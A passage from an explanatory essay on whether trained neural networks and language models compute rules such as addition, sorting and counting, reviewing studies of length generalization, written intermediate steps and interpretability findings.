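Their theorem is about twins, which match a learner throughout its training and differ from it later. It applies to any learner that reads a coordinate when it answers. To construct a twin, one changes the learner's answers only where the coordinate has values that training never reached. For example, a twin might reverse strings of up to 40 symbols and output only zeros for longer ones, much as Kripke's quus gives 5 for large numbers.

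If a learner reads only coincidences and has a limited number of internal states, long enough training inputs can rule out every wrong rule it might be following. It can encounter only finitely many situations, so there are only finitely many such rules, and each fails on some input of finite length. A learner of this kind that is right on all inputs up to the longest of these lengths is right on every input its memory can hold.

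This answers Kripke's sceptic only if the learner's design is known. A controller with spare states could use them to track the length of short inputs, then change its answers once an input is longer than any in training. He and Wu acknowledge this, and their experiments produced an example.

### A memory made of rings

He and Wu built a machine following this plan. Its counters consist of rings, each of which returns to its starting point after a fixed number of steps. Rings of 3 and 4 steps return to the same combination only after 12 steps. Rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps have 28 positions in total and can distinguish 2,310 moments. A small trained network, again called the controller, turns the rings. It receives only the input symbol and whatever the memory holds for matching moments, not the positions of the rings.

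Because the controller has no access to the rings, the researchers could replace them after training. They trained machines to reverse strings of at most five symbols, then gave them rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 steps, which together distinguish 1,062,347 points in time. Every machine then reversed strings of a million symbols without error.

Smaller rings make it possible to predict the failures too. Let $L$ be the number of moments that the rings distinguish, which has nothing to do with the training length. When the machine reverses a string of $n$ random bits, with $n$ greater than $L$, its first $L$ answers are right. For each later answer, the rings stand where they also stood at a more recent moment, so the machine finds the wrong symbol. That symbol is nevertheless the same as the right one half the time. The expected share of correct symbols is therefore

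$$\frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}(n-L)}{n}$$

With rings of 5 and 8 steps, $L = 40$. Given a string of 80 bits, the machine gets the last 40 right. When it should output bit 40, the rings are in the same positions as they were at bit 80, so it outputs bit 80 again. On average it gets 20 of the remaining 40 bits right by chance, so its accuracy is $(40+20)/80$, or 75%.

Exact match would fall much faster. On a string of 41 bits, the machine has to guess correctly once, so it gets half of the strings right. On 50 bits it has to guess correctly ten times, which happens about once in a thousand strings, and on 80 bits it succeeds about once in a trillion. A drop from 100% to 0.1% within ten symbols looks like the collapse that Barman and colleagues attribute to a missing rule, but this machine still has the rule and has only run out of distinct moments.

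In the experiments, accuracy on reversal stayed within 0.27 percentage points of the predicted curve on average. Among the machines that made errors, those with larger rings made their first error later. A limit on memory explains these failures well, because they depend on load, more memory removes them, and the wrong symbols are the ones this procedure would find when its memory repeats.

In binary addition, by contrast, machines trained on sums of up to ten symbols learned a rule that matched addition on those sums but differed from it on longer ones, more often in the higher bits. The machines hadn't run out of memory, since their rings distinguished 2,310 moments and the test inputs had at most 500 symbols. When the training sums had up to twenty symbols, the wrong rule almost disappeared, and the machines got at least 99.2% of sums of two 100-bit numbers exactly right. This kind of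 machine can therefore fail because it runs out of memory or because it learned the wrong rule, and an experimenter can tell which by changing the rings.

He and Wu also found a way to detect an unreliable rule without using long inputs. They gave some controllers the number of the current step, then later shifted it so that short inputs came with step numbers from long ones. In reversal, duplication and a task with a stack, the shift changed at most 0.05% of the answers, and those controllers had perfect accuracy at length 500. In modular arithmetic, it changed between 33% and 55% of the answers, and accuracy at length 500 was only 29% to 67%. Without the shift, the answers on the same short inputs did not reveal this problem.

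None of this shows that a transformer has learned a rule that would work on longer inputs if it had more memory. He and Wu designed the memory themselves and trained only the controller. For comparison, they trained standard transformers on the same tasks. Nineteen runs learned the training lengths, but none kept working on longer inputs. One transformer reversed 40 symbols without error, but its accuracy had fallen to chance by length 50. The copying transformers that Guo and colleagues built with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13 are more like the ring machine, but a larger period would require training a new head.

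### Writing the steps down

A transformer that writes out its intermediate steps gets more memory and more computation, because every new token brings another pass through the layers. In principle, this removes the limit set by a fixed number of layers. But several studies before 2024 found, as Anil and colleagues had, that training on worked solutions did little to improve accuracy on inputs longer than those in training.

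Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, changed how the steps look. A Turing machine's tape at each moment is a copy of the tape a moment before, with one small change. They therefore had the model write each step as a slightly altered copy of the previous one. For 358 + 64, the steps in this format are

358+64 | 35i+6e(1,2) | 3f+g(1,22) | d+^(0,422) | 422

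The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column being added. In the second step, i and e are 8 and 4, which add to 12, so the bracket holds the carry, 1, and the answer so far, 2. The next step removes those digits, adds 5, 6 and the carry, and puts another 2 in front of the first. The ^ shows that the second number has no digits left.

This turns addition into repeated copying, so Hou and colleagues combined the written steps with Hard-ALiBi, an encoding Jelassi and colleagues designed for copying. A model with 150 million parameters, trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, got 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right. Accuracy was 97% for multiplying a 100-digit number by a one-digit or three-digit number. Other encodings did worse with the same written steps, and so did Hard-ALiBi without them.

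The model could attend to only its latest 500 tokens. A 100-digit sum takes about 16,000 symbols of working in this format, so nearly all of the working was outside that window by the time the model finished. This did no harm, because each step contains everything required for the next. The model needed only enough memory for two consecutive steps and the ability to copy reliably.

Copying with Hard-ALiBi fails when a stretch of text occurs twice (see the section on position encodings). Hou and colleagues' general method avoids this problem by excluding such repetition from the input and the working. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method therefore can't carry out every computation.

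### When written steps extend to greater lengths

Kraus and colleagues asked which procedures, written out step by step, a transformer can learn from short examples and then carry out on longer inputs. Earlier theorists had proved that a transformer that writes out its steps can imitate any Turing machine, but their proofs use parameters chosen by hand. As the parity results showed, training can find a very different solution from one built by hand.

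Transformers without written steps can only solve problems in TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve by counting and comparing. Kraus and colleagues begin by proving that written steps can't extend the C-RASP guarantee for longer inputs beyond this class if the model has a fixed set of tokens and a standard position encoding. Parity is in TC⁰, but evaluating nested logical formulas and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements are believed to be outside it.

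The difficulty comes from two operations the model needs to imitate a Turing machine: copying or addressing arbitrary places on the tape, and finding the latest of several entries for the same place. Neither can be written as a C-RASP program, so Kraus and colleagues replaced both with operations that can.

They handled addressing by giving each place its own marker, called a signpost token, much like the letters that Zhou and colleagues put in front of digits. To spare the model from having to find the latest entry for a place, they recorded changes instead of values. If the record for one place reads 0→1, 1→0, 0→1, the place has changed to 1 twice and from 1 once, so it now holds a 1. The model can work this out by comparing the two counts. They proved that, with both devices and an unlimited supply of markers, the idealized learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine and will continue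 to do so correctly at greater lengths.

A transformer can compute parity if it writes its intermediate steps in a suitable format. For 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", one word more than there are ones, and then repeats the last word as its answer. It determines when to stop by comparing the number of words it has written with the number of ones in the input. This comparison is no harder than majority, which transformers learn well. The model therefore never has to detect the effect of a single bit on an average over the whole string.

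The experiments used small transformers trained on inputs of up to length 30. With the new format, the models could still compute parity up to length 60, but they failed with a more ordinary record of the steps. On the task with five objects, models using markers alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and they did better still when they also recorded changes. These results come from the best three random seeds, which the researchers chose using inputs that included longer ones, so they show what such models can learn, not what they usually learn. Training also used random starting points, which gave every marker some practice. Any real supply of markers is finite, although a model with a maximum input length needs only finitely many.

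In another experiment, Kraus and colleagues gave pretrained models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a list of assignments to variables and asked for the final values without any written reasoning. They didn't change the models' parameters. The models did much better when a comment beside each line gave the old and new value, as in "node_b: 1 -> 0". So a model that fails on the plain list may have a usable procedure that it can't apply to that notation. But whoever wrote the comments had already worked out the old values, so the comments gave the models more than extra working memory.

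These results make it hard to interpret a model's failure when it writes out its steps. Two sets of written steps of similar length can give a model the same amount of extra memory, but it may be able to use only one of them.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the output limit

In 2025 researchers disagreed publicly about whether models had failed because they ran out of room to write. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, and the models had to list every move.

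The models did well on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks and failed completely on those with more. Near the point of collapse, they wrote less reasoning, although they were still under their token limit. Even when the prompt included the algorithm, they failed at about the same number of disks. The Apple researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out exact procedures.

A reply by Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed the failures to the test. It argued that the full list of moves for the larger puzzles exceeds a model's output limit, and that models sometimes stopped partway, writing that the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. Lawsen also showed that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the original test had no solution.

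The output limit can explain only some of the failures. If each move takes ten tokens and the limit is 64,000 tokens, the 32,767 moves needed for fifteen disks would take about 330,000 tokens and exceed the limit. Ten disks need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which fit within the limit, but the models were already failing at that size.

Occasional slips better explain the failures on smaller puzzles. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. The decline looks sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Slips wouldn't explain why the models wrote less near the point where accuracy collapsed, which suggests that they had stopped working through the moves.

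A correct program also doesn't show that a model could have carried out the moves itself, because the computer running the program carries them out. The model may have learned the program in training, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

### Losing count

Counting needs less memory than almost any other task, because it only requires keeping the count so far. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked 126 language model variants to count the letters in sequences such as "a, a, a, a" without tools. They tested each model on 16 random lengths around a target. If its average error was below 5% of the target, they moved on to longer sequences. Otherwise, they narrowed down the length at which it began to fail.

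Every model had a boundary, and it was always far below the maximum input length. The 5% threshold would allow small miscounts, but closer tests found that models typically counted exactly up to a point and then failed abruptly. Their wrong answers were far from the true number, and were often 500, 1,000 or 2,000. About 5% of the answers contained no usable number.

Variants that reason at length used several times as many tokens as the matching ordinary models, but their boundaries barely changed and sometimes fell. GPT-5.4 mini miscounted more when it also had to answer a question about reasoning or code than when the prompt contained an equal amount of irrelevant code. Keeping a second count interfered less than answering such a question.

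Dai and Fan then examined the internal vectors of Gemma 3 27B, an open model that made its first error at 27 items. While the model counted correctly, these vectors moved steadily in one direction as the number of items grew, so a simple calculation could recover the count from them. This pattern vanished where the answers went wrong, and the model defaulted to answers such as 60 and 100.

They also tested whether the pattern affected the answer by replacing the model's vectors for a 10-item sequence with vectors from sequences of other lengths, stretched or squeezed to fit. The answer changed when they replaced the vectors of the repeated letters in the middle layers, or only the last vector before the answer in the late layers. The model apparently builds up the count along the sequence and later transfers it to the position where it produces the answer.

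Dai and Fan compare this to counting on fingers. They conclude that the models have a finite number of internal states that resemble counts but no rule for counting, and that they stop appearing to follow one when the states run out.

The comparison with fingers supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because a child who counts on ten fingers and gets lost at eleven follows the rule for counting but has nowhere to keep the result. Interference from a second task also points to a shared resource, as Dai and Fan say, and people also lose count when someone asks them a difficult question.

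Other findings favour their reading. Changing the repeated letter or the separator moved the boundary for several models, sometimes with almost no change in the number of tokens. The choice of letter shouldn't affect a general counter with limited room. Dai and Fan also tried to restore the count in Gemma on sequences that were too long, by moving the last vector to where the count direction should have put it. This didn't reliably restore the correct answer. If the model had lacked only room for a larger number, the correction should have helped more often, although the count may involve more than this one direction.

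The extra reasoning is a weaker test than it seems, because the prompt asked for a single number. A model could extend its memory by numbering the letters in writing ("a1, a2, a3"), but nothing in the experiment ensured that any model did so. The wild guesses also don't distinguish a model that can no longer read a real count from one that never had a rule. Both still have to output something, and a round number is a likely guess in either case.

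The safest description of Gemma is therefore that it counts up to 26 items of this kind. A stronger claim would require a change that extends the count without teaching the model any new numbers.

### Long sums in recent models

In February 2026, large models still did poorly on long sums. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code, which usually wrote a short program. It still made mistakes when it didn't use the program or copied the result wrongly.

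Most errors were of two kinds. In one, the model shifted one number relative to the other, for example adding 555555 + 123456 as if the first number were 5555550. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o usually shifted by three digits. Bie and colleagues link these shifts to tokens that contain several digits.

The other kind of error is a carrying mistake in a column that adds up to 9 or 10. In 452 + 341, the tens add up to 9, so nothing carries, but a model that carries anyway begins its answer with 8 instead of 7. Together, the two kinds made up 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's.

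The model got borderline carries wrong largely at random, as if it had the same small chance $p$ of failing at each one. Its chance of getting a sum with $n$ borderline carries right is then $(1-p)^n$. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 of them, so with $p = 1\%$ the model would get 83% of such sums right. An adder that follows the right rule but can't always tell 9 from 10 would produce this pattern. The shifts look more like a failure to find the right digits. Both kinds of error fit a system that is adding, and a lack of precision explains them better than a lack of working memory.

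Results have improved since. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, found no model in May 2025 that could multiply two particular nine-digit numbers. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got this product and six easier ones right in all five attempts. The expected answer for the nine-digit product contained a rounding error in the earlier run, so the two results for that product aren't exactly comparable.

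*Sketchpad* (November 2026) reports a larger test with 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the ten language models tested, got 217 right. Its three errors were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits. Those answers were complete and well within the token limit, so it hadn't run out of space to write.

There were 20 problems at each length, so the model got 37 of the 40 sums at these two lengths right. Those sums contain 26,000 columns, so if each wrong total came from a single faulty column, the model made about one mistake in 9,000 columns. Few people would do as well on paper. GPT-6.1 Sol still can't add by the standard Wei proposed, under which one wrong answer is enough to show that a model can't, but on any standard that allows for slips, it is more natural to say that it adds and occasionally makes a mistake.

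### The network and its paper

When a model succeeds only with written steps or a tool, it isn't obvious what computed the sum. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about pencil and paper applies to a transformer if the record only stores what the transformer has written.

Hou and colleagues' model meets this condition fairly well. The network generates every symbol of the working, and the surrounding program only keeps the latest 500. We can reasonably say that this network computes addition with a written record, as we say that a person can do long sums on paper. This leaves open whether it can also add in a single pass.

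*Sketchpad* describes a system that moves more of the procedure outside the network. A small model that processes images and text carries out single steps, such as adding 5 and 6 with no carry. Ordinary code arranges the digits and runs the outer loops that select the next step. The combined system got all 220 problems right, and *Sketchpad* offers a mathematical guarantee for the model's steps, provided the code works correctly. The combined system computes the sum, with the network performing the additions within each column.

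With a calculator, the network contributes even less. It identifies the request as addition, passes the numbers to the calculator and copies the result. *Sketchpad* points out that the tool is exact but moves the computation outside the network.

One way to distinguish memory from the part that computes is to ask what an engineer would have to change to make the system compute something else, such as addition without carrying. The engineer would change the network's parameters in Hou and colleagues' model, and the calculator in a system that uses one. Neither change involves the written record, which is a good reason to count it as memory. Column labels and comments with old values are intermediate cases, because a program or a person has to do some of the work before the network starts.

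A network also has to be able to use the extra room to write. When Barman and colleagues supplied the recursive rule for addition and had models write out every state, Qwen3-32B got 39% of 35-digit sums right, compared with 26% when it answered directly and 14% when it reasoned step by step in its own way. The other models nearly always did worse with the supplied rule than with the better of the other two methods. The parameters and the token limit were the same throughout, so having room to write was not enough. Qwen3-32B's gain can't be attributed to extra memory alone, because the prompt that asked for the steps also told the model how to add.

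## Whether the internal procedure can decide: sorting and addition inside trained models

Researchers can also remove or alter one part of a network at a time and see how the output changes, to learn how the network reaches its answers. This approach is called mechanistic interpretability. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, by Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, is a good test of whether it can settle questions that a model's answers cannot, because the paper's models all scored perfectly on short lists but very differently on long ones.

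### Two groups of sorting models

Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, drawn at random from 1 to a maximum $N$, usually 256. The models read each list, then output its numbers one at a time, smallest first. Each layer had one attention head, and the models had no position encoding that could break down on longer lists. Each model trained on about 246 million random lists and reached 100% measured accuracy.

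The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained model and tested it again on lists of 16. Nearly all the models either still sorted every list correctly or sorted almost none. The researchers call the first group single-stage and the second two-stage. Removing the first attention layer ruined every model's performance.

The models differed only in their random starting parameters, and the researchers could control the outcome by changing the size of these parameters. With numbers up to 128, 26% of models became two-stage when both layers started at the same scale. All of them did when the second layer's scale was 30% larger, and none did when the first layer's was 20% larger.

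The two-stage models went on to sort much longer lists almost perfectly. The single-stage models did not.

Models in both groups sort by repeatedly finding the next larger number after the one they have just written. Suppose a list contains 40, 43, 47 and 90, and the model has just written 40. In a single-stage model, the first attention layer typically gives most weight to 43 but also some to 47 and other nearby numbers. The rest of the network apparently picks the right number from this mixture, since the answer can be correct even when another number got the most weight. An average of 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4% of the attention on lists of 16, compared with 8.7 on lists of 128, so the network has more candidates to choose from on longer lists.

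In a two-stage model, the first attention layer mostly handles cases in which the next number is close, and the second handles larger gaps. For gaps in between, Gatmiry and colleagues think the first layer supplies a rough upper limit, so the second only has to search between the current number and that limit. To test this, they took models that had just written 250 and forced the first layer to attend to a number they chose. The second layer's attention usually peaked between 250 and the chosen number. The peak moved up as they chose larger numbers, but levelled off at about 300.

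### Longer lists are more crowded

The numbers in a list are all different and none exceeds $N$, so longer lists have smaller gaps. A list of $K$ numbers leaves $N-K$ numbers unused. On average, these spread equally over $K+1$ places: below the smallest number, above the largest, and between each pair of neighbours. The average gap between neighbours is therefore

$$1 + \frac{N-K}{K+1} = \frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

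The chance that a particular gap is exactly 1 is $K/N$. For $N = 512$, this gives:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30.2 | 3% |
| 128 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 512 | 1.0 | 100% |

A list of 512 must contain every number from 1 to 512, so all its gaps are 1.

A test on longer lists therefore changes both how much the model must sort and how closely the numbers are spaced. Gatmiry and colleagues separated the two by giving the models short lists of consecutive integers in random order, such as the numbers from 100 to 115. Only the two-stage models could sort them. These lists were no longer than those in training, so close spacing alone was enough to make the single-stage models fail.

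The models can sort lists that contain an isolated pair of consecutive numbers. About 38% of random lists of 16 numbers up to 512 contain at least one such pair, and a model that got them wrong could not have scored 100%. But with numbers up to 256, fewer than one in $10^{22}$ random lists of 16 consists entirely of consecutive integers, so the models almost certainly never saw one in training, and an ordinary test would not include one either.

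### A mistake on short lists

When a model fails on 41-digit sums, we can still say that it computes $\text{add}_{40}$. We can't make a similar claim about the single-stage models. Let $\text{sort}_{16}$ be the function that sorts every list of up to 16 different numbers in the allowed range. The numbers from 100 to 115 form such a list, and the single-stage models sort it incorrectly, so they don't compute even $\text{sort}_{16}$. The mistake behind their failure on long lists also occurs on some short ones, but tests on random short lists hadn't revealed it.

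Strictly speaking, the two-stage models don't compute $\text{sort}_{16}$ either. In an appendix, Gatmiry and colleagues left a wide gap between two neighbouring numbers and tested whether a model could get from one to the next. Every model handled gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it, though two-stage models usually handled larger gaps than single-stage models with the same training length. Random long lists rarely contain wide gaps, so this weakness hardly affects the length test. A two-stage model can sort almost any random list of 200 numbers and still fail on a list of 16 that contains a large enough gap.

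A good description of what these models can do would therefore specify the spacing of the numbers rather than the length of the input, much as $\text{parity}_{20}$ limits the number of ones rather than the length of the string.

How well the single-stage models told close numbers apart depended on their training. When all the numbers were consecutive, models trained on lists of 32 got 89% of the positions right, and those trained on lists of 64 got all of them right. The design was the same, so it can't have stopped the other models from telling close numbers apart. This counts against defending the models by comparing them to a balance that can't distinguish stones less than a gram apart but still compares weights within its limits of precision.

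In one set of experiments with two attention heads per layer, every model used only one stage, yet all of them could sort longer lists. So using only one stage didn't by itself cause the failure either.

### Finding the smallest number

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing duplicates. The models again fell into two groups, but now the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

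The two-stage models made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage models handled these lists better but had more trouble with some lists containing duplicates. The researchers suggest a reason. If the smallest number has attention score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the next smallest has score $a_2$, the smallest gets more weight than all the copies together only if

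$$e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a_1 - a_2 > \ln n$$

The scores have to differ by 0.7 with two copies and by 4.6 with 100 copies. A second layer may help a model achieve the larger difference.

A third task was making change by always taking the largest coin that fits. For a target of 40 with coins of 25, 10 and 5, the model should output the remainders 15, 5 and 0. Here, models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the groups were less distinct.

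So to tell whether a model will handle longer inputs, we need to know not only whether it uses the second layer, but also which inputs its procedure gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common with length. The simpler procedure doesn't always generalize better to longer inputs, although the idealized learner in the C-RASP theory relies on a preference for simplicity.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

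Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had already found different procedures in networks trained on the same task, modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1. The numbers in their task ran from 0 to 58, then started again at 0.

The networks represented each number as a point on a circle. Some added the angles of the two points, much as a clock hand moves three hours forward from 10. Nanda and colleagues had already found this procedure, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock procedure.

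Other networks used the "pizza" procedure, which takes the midpoint between the two points. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies towards 9. Both midpoints are on the line from 3 to 9, and 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 both come to 6 on the clock. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line nearest the midpoint.

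The weak point is pairs of opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. For numbers $a$ and $b$, the two procedures give a possible answer $c$ the scores

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle that represents 1. On an ordinary clock, $w$ is 30 degrees. When $a$ and $b$ are six hours apart, the first factor in the pizza score is $\cos 90° = 0$, so every answer gets the same score.

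The networks reduced this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle were closer together on another. When the researchers left a pizza network with only one circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, as expected from the pizza procedure. A clock network's accuracy did not depend on this difference.

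Knowing the procedure therefore let the researchers predict which sums a damaged network would get wrong. They couldn't use it to predict where errors begin on longer inputs, because this task has no longer inputs. It has only $59 \times 59 = 3{,}481$ input pairs, few enough to check them all.

### How language models add small numbers

Large language models learn addition from ordinary text, and researchers disagree about how they perform it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama3-8B and three other models. A circuit is a small set of interacting components that carries out a specific function (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026). Llama3-8B represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, and the study used only numbers and answers in that range.

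Nikankin and colleagues found that individual neurons, the units of the small networks that follow attention, act as simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to different features, such as whether the first number is even. Each rule has a small effect, but together they make 158 the most probable answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a problem reduced performance much more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

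This account doesn't predict well where errors occur. The researchers compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the wrong ones, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. The rules pushed only slightly less strongly towards the right answer in those cases. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 also doesn't directly help with a total of 5,000. The model needs more than one token to write such a number. It might reuse its rules for each part, but the study didn't test this.

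Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account of three models, including GPT-J, a model from 2021 that Nikankin and colleagues also studied. They found that the models represent a number $a$ partly by its size and partly by its position on four dials:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad\text{for } T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

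The dial with $T = 10$ shows the last digit, and the one with $T = 100$ shows the number's position between 0 and 99. To compute 36 + 59, the model turns the first dial from 6 to 5 and the second from 36 to 95. In GPT-J, attention brings the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 produce the dials for the sum, and later layers convert these into an answer. Removing the dials from the model's vectors harmed addition about as much as removing the entire vectors. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two sets of dials, and they suspect that Llama3.1-8B also uses other methods.

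The dials help to explain GPT-J's mistakes. The model got 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too small and 27.9% were 10 too large. The answers that were 10 too small were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which counts against a forgotten carry as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the step that converts the dials into an answer. This step gives high scores to numbers with the right last digit, so 85 and 105 also score highly when the answer is 95, and it slightly favours smaller numbers.

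This explains what the wrong answers look like, but not how far the procedure extends. GPT-J arranges its vectors for three-digit numbers differently, so the evidence for the dials covers only numbers up to 99.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds whenever a total ends in 5 could count as one rule in a bag or as part of a dial. Nikankin and colleagues think such periodic features are only part of the mechanism.

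In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, computes 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the total as near 92 and another that uses a memorized table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume, 1995, from the volume number and the year the journal was founded, so the entry wasn't tied to sums written with a plus sign. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

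If Claude's two paths combine in this simple way, the answer should be off by exactly 10 when the rough estimate is off by more than 5. If the correct sum is 95, for instance, an estimate of 89 would favour 85. But the study covered two-digit sums, so it doesn't show where errors would begin on longer ones.

### Predicting which digits will be wrong

A more recent study makes predictions for individual digits. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the total from the left, so at each column it has to anticipate the carry from all the columns to the right. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right, the exact carry comes from

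$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

and equals $\Phi$ rounded down. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The hundreds column therefore has $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$, and the carry is 1.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with a small random error and then rounds down. Mistakes should then be common when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. The model's mistakes followed this pattern, and the typical error in the estimate was 0.05 in the best fit.

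With an error of that size, the model would almost never get the carry wrong in the example above. It would be much less reliable on 141 + 230 + 331, where $\Phi$ for the hundreds column is 1.02. Its estimate of $\Phi$ would fall below 1 about 34% of the time, and it would then write 6 instead of 7 as the first digit of 702.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from the model's vectors. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, warn that a sufficiently powerful classifier can learn a task itself, so its success may be weak evidence about the network. But Wen, Zhu and colleagues also changed the vectors directly. Moving them towards a higher carry raised the digit the model wrote, and a smaller change was enough when the model was already close to the boundary. This is better evidence that the model uses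 the estimate, although the researchers haven't located the circuit that computes it.

Their result agrees with what Bie and colleagues found from the answers of larger models, which often made mistakes when the next column added up to 9 or 10. $\Phi$ is near 1 in those columns. Several of the models made fewer mistakes at the last such column, which has fewer digits to its right to take into account.

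This mechanism predicts which columns are risky, but not the length at which errors begin. If the error in the estimate stays the same, each extra column adds a similar risk, and accuracy declines steadily. Wen, Zhu and colleagues suspect that attention spread over a long input is one source of the error. If so, accuracy would decline faster. Either way, the model would have a correct rule for the carry but too little precision to apply it reliably, which is consistent with the resource-limit view.

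### Whether the procedure bears on the function

A model can add 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with a last digit. Objecting that this unfamiliar method isn't really addition is an objection to the procedure, and Marr's top level concerns only the function computed. If a clock network and a pizza network both give the right answer to all 3,481 pairs, they compute the same function. Similarly, a bag of heuristics that gave the right total for every two numbers below 1,000 would compute addition over that range.

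On the opposing view, a claim about a function also covers untested inputs, and the procedure determines what the system will do with them. Ignoring order, there are about $10^{25}$ ways to choose 16 numbers from 256, too many to test, so evidence about the procedure is also evidence about the function.

Davies and Khakzar compare research that looks only at outputs to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain people without referring to their minds. They consider studying outputs and studying internal workings complementary. They also describe Marr's top level as the goal of a system, meaning the desired transformation from inputs to outputs. In that sense, sorting could still be the right description of a network that often sorts incorrectly. But the claim in dispute here is about the function the network actually computes, so wrong answers count against that claim.

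The sorting models give some support to both positions. Both groups scored perfectly on random lists of 16, but removing a layer revealed a difference between them. Someone who knew how a single-stage model spreads its attention over nearby numbers would have had a reason to test it on a list whose numbers are close together. The procedure was therefore useful evidence about which function the model computes.

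But a single-stage model fails to compute $\text{sort}_{16}$ because it gives wrong answers on some short lists. If it sorted all these lists correctly, it would compute $\text{sort}_{16}$ even with only one stage. The removal test alone also couldn't show which group would fail on longer lists. The researchers had to test the models, and the result was the opposite for finding the minimum. So the procedure can help us discover which function a model computes, but it isn't part of what we claim when we name the function.

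Some would go further and say that the procedure determines which function a device computes, as with the adding machine and the stored table. The sorting models can't test this idea, because with at most $N$ different numbers, list length is bounded and the complete function is finite.

Addition applies to numbers of any length, but the studies of how language models add cover only short numbers. The carry rule in Qwen3-4B is the most promising candidate, because rounding $\Phi$ down gives the right carry for any number of columns. Kripke's sceptic would object that we can call the 0.05 an error only if we assume that the carry should change exactly at whole numbers. This objection is weaker here than against a record of correct answers, because the model's mistakes cluster around whole numbers, and they would have occurred elsewhere if the rule changed the carry at 1.3. The clustering doesn't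 show what the model does with numbers of more than ten digits, where its estimate of the carry might fail, as Gemma's internal count did on longer lists.
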